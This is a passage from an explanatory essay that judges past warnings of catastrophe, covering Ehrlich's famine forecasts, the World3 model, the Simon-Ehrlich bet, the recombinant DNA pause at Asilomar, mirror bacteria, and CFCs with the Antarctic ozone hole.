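The famines that did occur mostly had other causes. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although food production had not dropped significantly, according to research reviewed in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). Floods led people to expect a shortage, and the panic buying and speculation that followed produced one. Two famines in northern China, in the 1870s and the 1920s, followed similar weather, but the first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second about half a million, partly because relief could travel by transport links built in between. In recent decades, wars and governments that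 block food have caused most of the deadliest famines. The World Peace Foundation warns that famine deaths have risen again in recent years, but the rise is far smaller than the one Ehrlich forecast.

Ehrlich was right that population cannot grow for ever, which is a matter of arithmetic, but wrong about when and how growth would slow. The average woman now has fewer than half as many children as in 1968. He knew that birth rates had fallen in rich countries as they industrialised, but in 1971 he saw "no sign" of this in poor ones.

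### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a more careful case. Donella and Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems. They used a computer model called World3, which they developed from the work of Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book's prediction was conditional and very loosely dated. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book concluded that food, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply within the twenty-first century if humanity pursued growth without regard to environmental costs.

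World3 consists mainly of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as people, factories, farmland, minerals and pollution. The model calculates how much flows into and out of each stock, then uses the new levels to calculate the next flows. This creates feedback loops, in which a change in a stock comes back to affect the same stock:

- Reinforcing loops speed up change. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines with which to build factories.
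- Balancing loops resist change. If food per person falls, more people die, and the smaller population needs less food.

In the model's standard run, in which twentieth-century habits continue, mining companies use up the richest ores first. Each further ton then takes more machinery to extract, leaving less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment can't replace factories as fast as they wear out, and industry shrinks. Farms that depend on industry for fertiliser and fuel produce less food, and the death rate rises.

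Delays explain why growth overshoots a limit instead of leveling off there. Pollution can take years to do damage, and a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after families become smaller. The size of the overshoot depends on both the growth rate and the delay. If demand grows by 3% a year and people respond to a limit only 20 years after passing it, demand will by then be 1.03²⁰ = 1.81 times the limit. With a five-year delay, it would be only 1.16 times the limit.

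People can exceed a limit for a while by drawing on reserves, for example by catching fish faster than they breed. If this also reduces what nature can supply later, the limit falls. Demand then has to drop below the old limit, and the overshoot becomes a collapse.

### Prices, substitutes and technical progress

Within a year, the economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of model in *World dynamics: measurement without data* (1973), arguing that it left out prices, the substitution of one material for another, and technical progress. According to Bardi, a defender of *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus's direct target was Forrester's earlier and simpler model, although his attack clearly extended to World3.

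The missing process is a balancing loop. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. Mining companies then look for more copper and mine poorer deposits, scrap dealers recycle more, and telephone companies switch to glass fibre. Each makes or saves money by easing the shortage, so none of them needs to care about the planet's limits.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on this loop. Suppose that a mineral would last *S* years at the present rate of use. If use grows continuously at a rate *g*, it lasts

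ln(1 + *gS*) / *g* years.

A mineral supply that would last 400 years at the present rate of use lasts only 85 if use grows by 3% a year. Doubling the supply adds just 22 years, so the modellers expected little from new discoveries. But if output still grows by 3% a year while engineers reduce the amount of the mineral in each unit of output by 4% a year, total use falls by about 1% a year. All future use then adds up to about 100 years' worth at the present rate, which leaves three-quarters of the original supply unused.

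The second result is no better established than the first. Some uses require a minimum amount of material, such as the metal in a wire, and nobody can promise that savings of 4% a year will continue forever. The example shows that the assumed rate of technical progress determines the result, so both the modellers and their critics needed evidence for the rate they chose.

In a second paper from 1973, on energy, Nordhaus thought that any resource shortage would probably appear first in energy. The price of oil roughly quadrupled that winter, and to many readers the book seemed to be coming true. Nordhaus (1992) listed high oil prices among the reasons the debate had found such an eager audience. But producers had cut output for political reasons while plenty of oil remained underground, so the shock was weak evidence about depletion. It did show that buyers respond to prices, as rich countries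 cut the amount of oil they used per unit of output over the following decade.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought prices could settle the argument. He challenged anyone who believed resources were running out to choose a raw material and a date more than a year away. If the material's inflation-adjusted price had risen by then, he would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him the difference. In September 1980, Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten and a settlement date ten years later.

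All five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. The real price of the basket fell by 36%, according to *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), and Ehrlich's side sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. That was the difference, in 1990 dollars, between the about $1,580 the metals would have been worth if they had kept pace with inflation and the about $1,000 they were worth.

Many people took the result of Ehrlich's bet as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, checked this by pricing the same basket in other decades between 1900 and 2008. They found that Ehrlich would have won most of the bets. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the margin as wide.

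Their result doesn't show that Ehrlich was right, either. The decade-long bets that could start in each of 99 years overlap heavily, so a single boom in metal prices affects many of them. Only about ten separate decades fit into the period. If each were a coin toss, one side or the other would win at least seven about a third of the time. Pooley and Tupy, who reject the view that Simon was merely lucky, re-examined the data up to 2019.

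Metal prices are also a poor measure of scarcity over ten years. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices show how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. Prices also respond to recessions, new mines and politics. In 1985, for example, an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed, which helped Simon but had nothing to do with the amount of tin in the ground. *The Population Bomb* was also mainly about food, and a fall in metal prices is little evidence about famine.

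The choice of what to bet on mattered as much as the forecasting. According to *Care to Wager Again*, Ehrlich and a colleague offered Simon a new bet in 1995, which he refused. Donella Meadows described another wager that ended a few months after Simon's. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, when 1990 set temperature records. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his own opinion. A loser can easily dismiss a single bet this way, because even a good forecaster loses some.

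### Fifty years of comparisons with data

Researchers can test World3 over a longer period because its authors published several scenarios. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) reports that Graham Turner found the standard run fitted best, first with 30 years of data and then with 40. But when *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model, two others came closest. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The four scenarios rarely differed much in fit.

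Nebel and colleagues went further by adjusting the model itself. A commentary on their work, *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, explains that they ran the model thousands of times, varying 35 parameters to find the closest match to eight data series. Nebel and colleagues report that the recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most variables peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

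These studies are evidence against the claim that events have already refuted *The Limits to Growth*. Its model, World3, described the growth of the past fifty years fairly well. But the feedback loops that cause a collapse in the model have little effect until growth gets near the limit, so data from the growth years can hardly test them. In a simple model where growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit people have used, a 3% growth rate falls only to 2.7% by the time they have used a tenth of it, a drop that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

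Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, note that the model's figures for non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against the available data. Resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, and pollution causes it in Herrington's better-fitting scenario. Recalibration also cannot add a missing feedback loop, because changing the parameters only alters the strength and speed of the loops World3 already has.

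These forecasts can soon be properly tested. According to Resilience, industrial output in the standard run starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. If industrial output is still growing steadily in the late 2030s, both the standard run and the recalibrated version will have failed. A fall in output would support them only if costlier resources or pollution had caused it, because a war or a financial crisis could produce the same decline.

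### Looking for the missing feedback

The first section suggested testing whether a structural argument still holds when the inventor, company and decade change. The argument about growth passes easily, since it would apply whichever country had industrialised first. Ehrlich's version failed anyway because he gave too little weight to how farmers, parents and governments would adapt. A balancing feedback that the forecaster omits or underrates can reverse the conclusion of a structural argument.

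A reader can look for such a loop by asking who will notice the problem early, whether they gain by acting on it, and whether they can act before the damage is done. For copper the answers are encouraging, because mine owners watch the price every day and profit from relieving a shortage. But nobody owns fish in the open sea until someone catches them, so a higher price can attract more boats and speed up the decline. People who emit greenhouse gases usually pay little or nothing for the damage, so they don't face a rising price that would discourage them as it grows. On this reasoning, World3's collapse from pollution deserves more attention than its collapse from exhausted mines.

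Critics who reply that "people will adapt" are as vague as forecasters who say "growth must end" unless the critics explain who will adapt, why, and how quickly.

### Scoring the two warnings

Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* need separate grades. Here, "capability" means what farming or industry would be able to do, according to each warning.

| Part | *The Population Bomb* | *The Limits to Growth* |
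|---|---|---|
| Capability | Wrong: farmers fed a much larger population | Right: industry and population kept growing into the new century |
| Date | Wrong: the 1970s passed without famines on that scale | Open: the standard run's decline is only now due |
| Mechanism | Wrong: war, politics and failed markets caused most later famines | Open: costly resources and pollution have not yet stopped growth |
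| Consequence | Wrong: famine deaths fell | Open |
| Remedy | Wrong: famine receded with and without compulsory population control | Open: no government has tried to halt growth on purpose |

If Ehrlich had made his forecast conditional, the consequence in his column would be "open", because governments did take precautions. His remedy was population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in parts of the world. A government that acts on a false alarm can therefore do serious harm, which the five marks do not record.

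## Recombinant DNA: a warning by the scientists who did the work

Unlike Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist writing about farming, the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 were writing about their own experiments, and they stopped doing some of them. They gave no date for a disaster and admitted that they had no evidence one would happen. Within about four years, most of them had concluded that the danger was very small. Their warning is therefore a good case for studying what separates a false alarm from an averted harm.

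### The experiment that Paul Berg postponed

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They cut it with restriction enzymes, proteins that recognise a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which fit any DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it came from. A biologist can therefore join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and the bacteria will copy the toad gene too.

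In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Pollack feared that the hybrid DNA would get into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and put off that part of the work.

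In January 1973, about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. One speaker suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected that the dead might include people with no connection to the research.

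By that summer, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

### What Berg and colleagues feared

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, addressed scientists throughout the world. The eleven signatories included Watson, Boyer and Cohen. They pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. They asked their colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment:

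- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses.

For experiments that would put animal DNA into bacteria, the scientists asked only for careful thought beforehand. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to have the hazards tested and guidelines written, and they called for an international meeting.

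Berg and his co-signatories said their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". To cause an epidemic, a bacterium would have to escape, survive outside the laboratory, keep or pass on the foreign DNA, and do harm with it. If each step has a one in two chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is one in sixteen. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of all four is one in 100 million. In 1974 nobody had enough data to choose between such figures.

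According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all researchers observed the pause, although many protested. The pause held partly because the field was small and NIH paid for most of the American work. Pauses by competing AI developers lack both conditions.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 molecular biologists from thirteen countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. The panel on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Watson called for ending the pause without adopting the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had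 changed in six months.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen.

NIH turned the statement into detailed guidelines in 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment:

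- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets, and P3 kept the whole laboratory under negative air pressure.
- Biological containment began at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, known as K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required an altered strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

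The two kinds of containment reinforce each other. If someone spilled a million EK2 bacteria, about one bacterium would be expected to survive for every hundred such spills. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* needed only P1, the lowest level, while work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells needed P4, the highest.

This system relied on risk estimates that were mostly guesses, and its rules restricted the experiments that could have improved them. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

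### The polyoma experiments

The first reassuring evidence was about the bacterium, K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that a piece of foreign DNA would not make K-12 cause epidemics. Berg and his colleagues could soon also point to more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and no sign of harm. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if one investigation in a thousand started an epidemic, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%.

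A direct test of the feared mechanism was more informative. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, chose polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in newborn hamsters and is not known to infect people. Even a very small dose makes mice produce antibodies, so a blood test can detect infection in a mouse that looks healthy.

Rowe, Martin and their colleagues inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into a weakened K-12 strain, and fed or injected the living bacteria into mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid and injected it, mice became infected, so the DNA could still cause infection. Some constructs with two copies joined end to end could also infect mice by injection, but far less readily than the virus.

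If bacteria had been a good vehicle for spreading tumour viruses, these experiments should have shown it. They indicated that K-12 was very unlikely to make a virus of this kind more infectious. They did not test toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or bacteria that were already dangerous.

The historian Susan Wright has criticised the choice of weakened bacteria. According to Grist, she found in the transcript of a planning meeting that one scientist thought known pathogens made more scientific sense but were the wrong choice politically. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also charges that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published those results. Unless she meant other results, the second charge seems wrong, because *Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979. Her criticism of the strain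 is stronger, because a test with weakened bacteria gives little evidence about bacteria that thrive in the gut. The test was still fair for the experiments that most laboratories wanted to do, since they also used K-12.

NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, a few weeks before the first polyoma papers appeared. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this first relaxation to the absence of harmful side effects. The polyoma results strengthened the case for the much larger relaxation that followed. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

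### False alarm, averted harm or reasonable precaution

Whether precautions were reasonable depends on what people knew when they took them, not on whether the harm would have happened otherwise. A false alarm can therefore still have justified precautions, just as someone can be right to leave the house when burnt toast sets off the smoke detector.

Three kinds of evidence can separate a false alarm from an averted harm:

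- A test of the mechanism. The polyoma experiments reproduced the feared route on purpose and found it far less dangerous than the virus alone.
- A period without the precautions. If strict containment had been holding back an epidemic, accidents should have become more frequent as thousands of laboratories returned to ordinary practice. In three decades of research, nobody accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen.
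- A natural comparison. Bacteria exchange genes in nature, and by the late 1970s there was growing evidence that some supposedly novel combinations arise without human help.

All three suggest that the warning about accidental epidemics from ordinary laboratory work was a false alarm. The evidence is unusually good because governments seldom relax a precaution so far and then monitor the results. Critics often call a warning a false alarm on much weaker evidence, as a European study of alleged cases found.

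The argument over whether the pause was reasonable has lasted longer. Watson came to regret signing the letter and dismissed the fears as baseless. Berg changed his mind about the danger but still supported the decision to pause. In September 1977 he sent another signatory, Daniel Nathans, several drafts of a public letter that described their early concern as premature and probably unwarranted (Berg, 1977). At the time he was trying to stop Congress from regulating the research, so he had a motive to play down the risk, although the later evidence supports him. He has since argued that the early caution may have contributed a good deal to the technology's success. Shared rules let laboratories proceed and calmed the public.

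In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, estimates the total delay at no more than two or three years. He argues that what was known in 1973 or 1975 gave no firm basis for estimating the harm. Fredrickson goes further and would bar anyone judging Asilomar from mentioning that the hazards never appeared. That rule is right for judging the decision, but anyone judging the warning needs to consider whether the hazards appeared.

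The critics' best argument is that some of the ignorance was avoidable. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid panel had also considered such calculations. The debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this work, and the specialists in infectious disease settled the matter only two years later.

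The pause still seems justified, because it was short and the possible harm was very large. Suppose the delay did as much harm as 1,000 deaths, and an epidemic would have killed a million people. The pause was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an epidemic by more than one in a thousand, and nobody in 1974 could confidently put the risk below that. The later rules are harder to defend. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, and by early 1979 even Singer was complaining that NIH was relaxing them too slowly.

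### Deliberate misuse

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. But the plasmid panel suggested in its report that military use might be the greatest danger, and called for a treaty to prohibit it.

Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting. Two came from the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow, whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had helped persuade the Soviet leadership to use the new genetics for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had joined it but was secretly expanding its weapons programme under a civilian front, Biopreparat.

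Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists who left it, notably Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. They described work on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague, anthrax and other diseases, which was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to defer. In 1997 Russian researchers published a study in which they added genes from a related bacterium to anthrax, and the altered strain overcame a standard vaccine in hamsters. President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, but its full results remain secret. There is no good evidence that anyone has used an engineered strain as a weapon.

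Polyoma tests and decades of safe laboratory work show that dangerous bacteria rarely arise by accident. They are no evidence against the danger from weapons programmes, which deliberately select for the properties that make bacteria dangerous.

### Mirror life: a warning before the capability

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life mostly uses one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

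Adamala and her colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to detect or destroy such a bacterium, because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could therefore cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The researchers say it could find food even though many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, because some have no handedness and engineers could give it the means to use others.

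They thought building one would take at least a decade, and they asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. Like Berg, Adamala gave up her own research, which had been towards a mirror cell.

Scientists discussed the warning at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. Much of the debate since then has been about where to draw the line, for instance whether anyone should build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and restraint still depends mainly on researchers and funders.

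Berg's pause lasted months and was followed by tests, but researchers have no equally safe way to test a whole mirror organism. If every laboratory follows the advice not to build one, nobody will learn directly whether the advice prevented a catastrophe or blocked a harmless technology. Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism, such as by exposing immune cells to mirror versions of bacterial molecules. A strong response would weaken the warning without anyone having to build the organism.

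### Scoring the 1974 letter

Berg and his colleagues wrote only that harmful DNA "might possibly" spread, and the absence of recorded harm cannot disprove that possibility. The marks are based on reading their letter as a claim that the danger was serious enough to stop work.

| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right | Biologists learned to join DNA from almost any species and copy it in bacteria |
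| Date | None | Berg and his colleagues gave no date for any event |
| Mechanism | Wrong | Foreign DNA did not turn laboratory *E. coli* into a bacterium that spreads disease |
| Consequence | Wrong | No epidemic followed when most experiments returned to ordinary precautions |
| Remedy | Partly right | The tests they asked for answered much of the question, but most experiments did not need strict containment |

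The two "wrong" marks apply to accidents in ordinary research. NIH still restricts some experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance, so no one knows from experience how dangerous those experiments would be without controls. For mirror life, all five marks are open.

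## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer: right about the harm, wrong about where and how

Unlike the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA, the two chemists who warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974 estimated how much ozone would be lost. Over the next ten years other scientists revised their estimate up and then down. In 1985 a British team reported an ozone loss over Antarctica that was much larger than any of these estimates. Nobody had expected the loss there, and no forecast had included the reactions that caused it. Governments then restricted the gases, and scientists have since tried to calculate how much harm this averted.

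### How a spray can could damage the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, mainly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, annual sales of aerosol cans that used them had reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

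Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, published in *Nature* in 1974, worked out where these gases end up:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. They last for decades, long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere.
2. Strong UV radiation there breaks the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
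4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a Columbia University summary of the paper. The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a stable compound that sinks into the lower atmosphere and dissolves in rain.

Waiting for proof was risky because CFCs are long-lived. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, 61% of any release is still in the air 50 years later, so a ban cannot quickly undo the damage.

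Rowland and Molina predicted that rising levels of CFCs could destroy 7 to 13% of stratospheric ozone over the next 100 years, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a critical account in a libertarian magazine. Ozone loss would harm people by letting more ultraviolet (UV) radiation reach the ground. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that UV at the ground rises by about 2% for each 1% of ozone lost, and cited a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer.

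### Ten years of changing estimates

The academy and its research council estimated the eventual ozone loss four times in eight years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) includes the first two figures, and a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline includes the other two.

| Year | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
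| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

Estimates of ozone loss changed because chemists were still measuring the reactions that store or release chlorine. In 1976 Rowland, Molina and a colleague themselves pointed out that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which doesn't attack ozone, and the estimates fell. In 1977 other chemists found that a reaction that produces hydroxyl (OH) was much faster than previously thought. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, the other main compound that stores it, so the estimates rose. In the early 1980s, new measurements implied that the lower stratosphere contained less hydroxyl, and the estimates fell again.

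In 1984, six years after the United States banned CFCs from most aerosol cans, an observer could reasonably have thought that the warning was weakening. The latest estimate was less than a quarter of the one from five years before, and nobody had yet shown a clear worldwide loss. Jacobs reported that a British government study had called the significance of such estimates doubtful. According to Reason, the academy had concluded by 1984 that total ozone might increase. This was possible because methane and carbon dioxide were increasing too. Methane turns active chlorine into hydrogen chloride, and carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there.

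But the same figures were reason for caution. The 1979 estimate lay far outside the academy's 1982 range, and the 1982 and 1984 ranges did not overlap. The true uncertainty was therefore much wider than any single report suggested, and the next correction could have gone either way. Even the lowest estimate, a loss of 2 to 4%, meant 24,000 to 120,000 additional cases of skin cancer at the academy's own rate. Modellers at Harvard also calculated in 1984 that losses could grow much faster once chlorine reached a certain level.

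### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay, where the survey had kept records since the 1950s. The average for October, which is spring in Antarctica, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200, a loss that NJIT gives as 40%. A hundred Dobson units of ozone would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

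An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software flagged them as possible errors. In August, according to NJIT, a NASA scientist showed satellite images that confirmed the hole.

The 1974 mechanism could not explain a loss this large. It needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over the poles, and most of the chlorine there should have been locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In 1986 Susan Solomon and three colleagues, Rowland among them, proposed that cloud particles release it:

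1. During the dark winter, a belt of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica. The air becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the surface of the cloud particles. The chlorine escapes as chlorine gas (Cl₂), and the nitrogen stays behind as nitric acid, so it cannot easily recapture the chlorine.
3. When sunlight returns around August and September, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone.

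Mario Molina and his wife Luisa soon supplied another missing step. Two chlorine monoxide molecules can join, and sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms, so the cycle does not need free oxygen atoms. Because two molecules have to meet, doubling their concentration makes the reaction four times as fast. This helps explain why a moderate rise in chlorine produced such a sudden loss.

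Some scientists instead thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is very active. These two explanations and the chlorine explanation predicted different measurements. In 1986 and 1987, expeditions to Antarctica found too little nitrogen dioxide for the solar explanation and no sign of the rising air. In September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the vortex and found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell.

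The slower chemistry proposed in 1974 also destroys ozone, mainly around 40 kilometres up, where ozone declined until the late 1990s. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) still uses about 42 kilometres as one of its two indicator levels for ozone. But there is much less ozone at that height than lower down. Total ozone worldwide fell by about 4%, according to CHISE's *Ozone depletion*. That is at the top of the academy's 1984 range for the eventual loss, and it happened within about a decade. The academy's final estimate was therefore close for the world as a whole but gave no indication of the loss over Antarctica.

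### What the manufacturers objected

CFC manufacturers and their allies raised several objections between 1974 and the late 1980s, and scientists could test most of them:

- CFCs might break down in soil or the sea before reaching the stratosphere. Measurements near the ground showed that most of the CFCs ever released were still in the air, and balloons in 1975 found them in the stratosphere, thinning out with height about as the theory predicted.
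- Volcanoes and sea spray release far more chlorine than CFCs do. But that chlorine dissolves in water, and rain removes nearly all of it first. Scientists also found growing amounts of hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, which comes mainly from the fluorine in CFCs.
- Nobody had measured a loss. This was a fair point for years, because ozone varies naturally by more than the few per cent that forecasters expected early on. The Antarctic measurements answered it for one region. In 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes.
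- There were no good substitutes. Manufacturers developed some once they expected regulation. By 1989 fifteen CFC producers were sponsoring a joint study of the safety of alternatives, according to an international assessment in the archive of NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In March 1988, days after the panel's report, it announced that it would stop. By then it also expected to sell the substitutes, so its decision doesn't show how strong the evidence would have had to be without that incentive.

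### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for research on the ozone layer, but could not agree on limits for CFCs. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries ten more years. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a manufacturer could gain little by moving to one of them. The research flights that settled the cause of the ozone hole were still under way, so governments agreed to act before they had the best evidence.

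Halving the use of gases that last for decades would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But the parties had agreed to review the science regularly, and in the 1990s they replaced the cut with a phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries. Every country has ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Richard Stolarski, an atmospheric scientist who had studied chlorine in the stratosphere since the early 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work so well and had been "pretty naive about the politics".

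Hydrofluorocarbons, a popular group of substitutes, contain no chlorine but strongly warm the climate. Governments agreed to reduce their use as well in the 2016 Kigali Amendment.

### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated an Earth where CFC use kept growing, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They used a computer model that calculates winds, temperatures and chemistry together, and assumed that CFCs and similar gases kept growing by 3% a year from the 1970s, well below the growth rate before the warning.

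In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole lasts all year. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone stays constant until about 2053. It then falls to almost nothing by 2058, as more air rises through the tropical stratosphere and cools it enough to start reactions like those in the Antarctic clouds. By 2060, according to the abstract of *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

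These results depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Over 90 years, a quantity grows about 14-fold at 3% a year but only 2.4-fold at 1%. *It's official*, a review of the study, notes that the model omits the warming of the sea surface by the additional CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases. The model also does not constrain how more UV radiation would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

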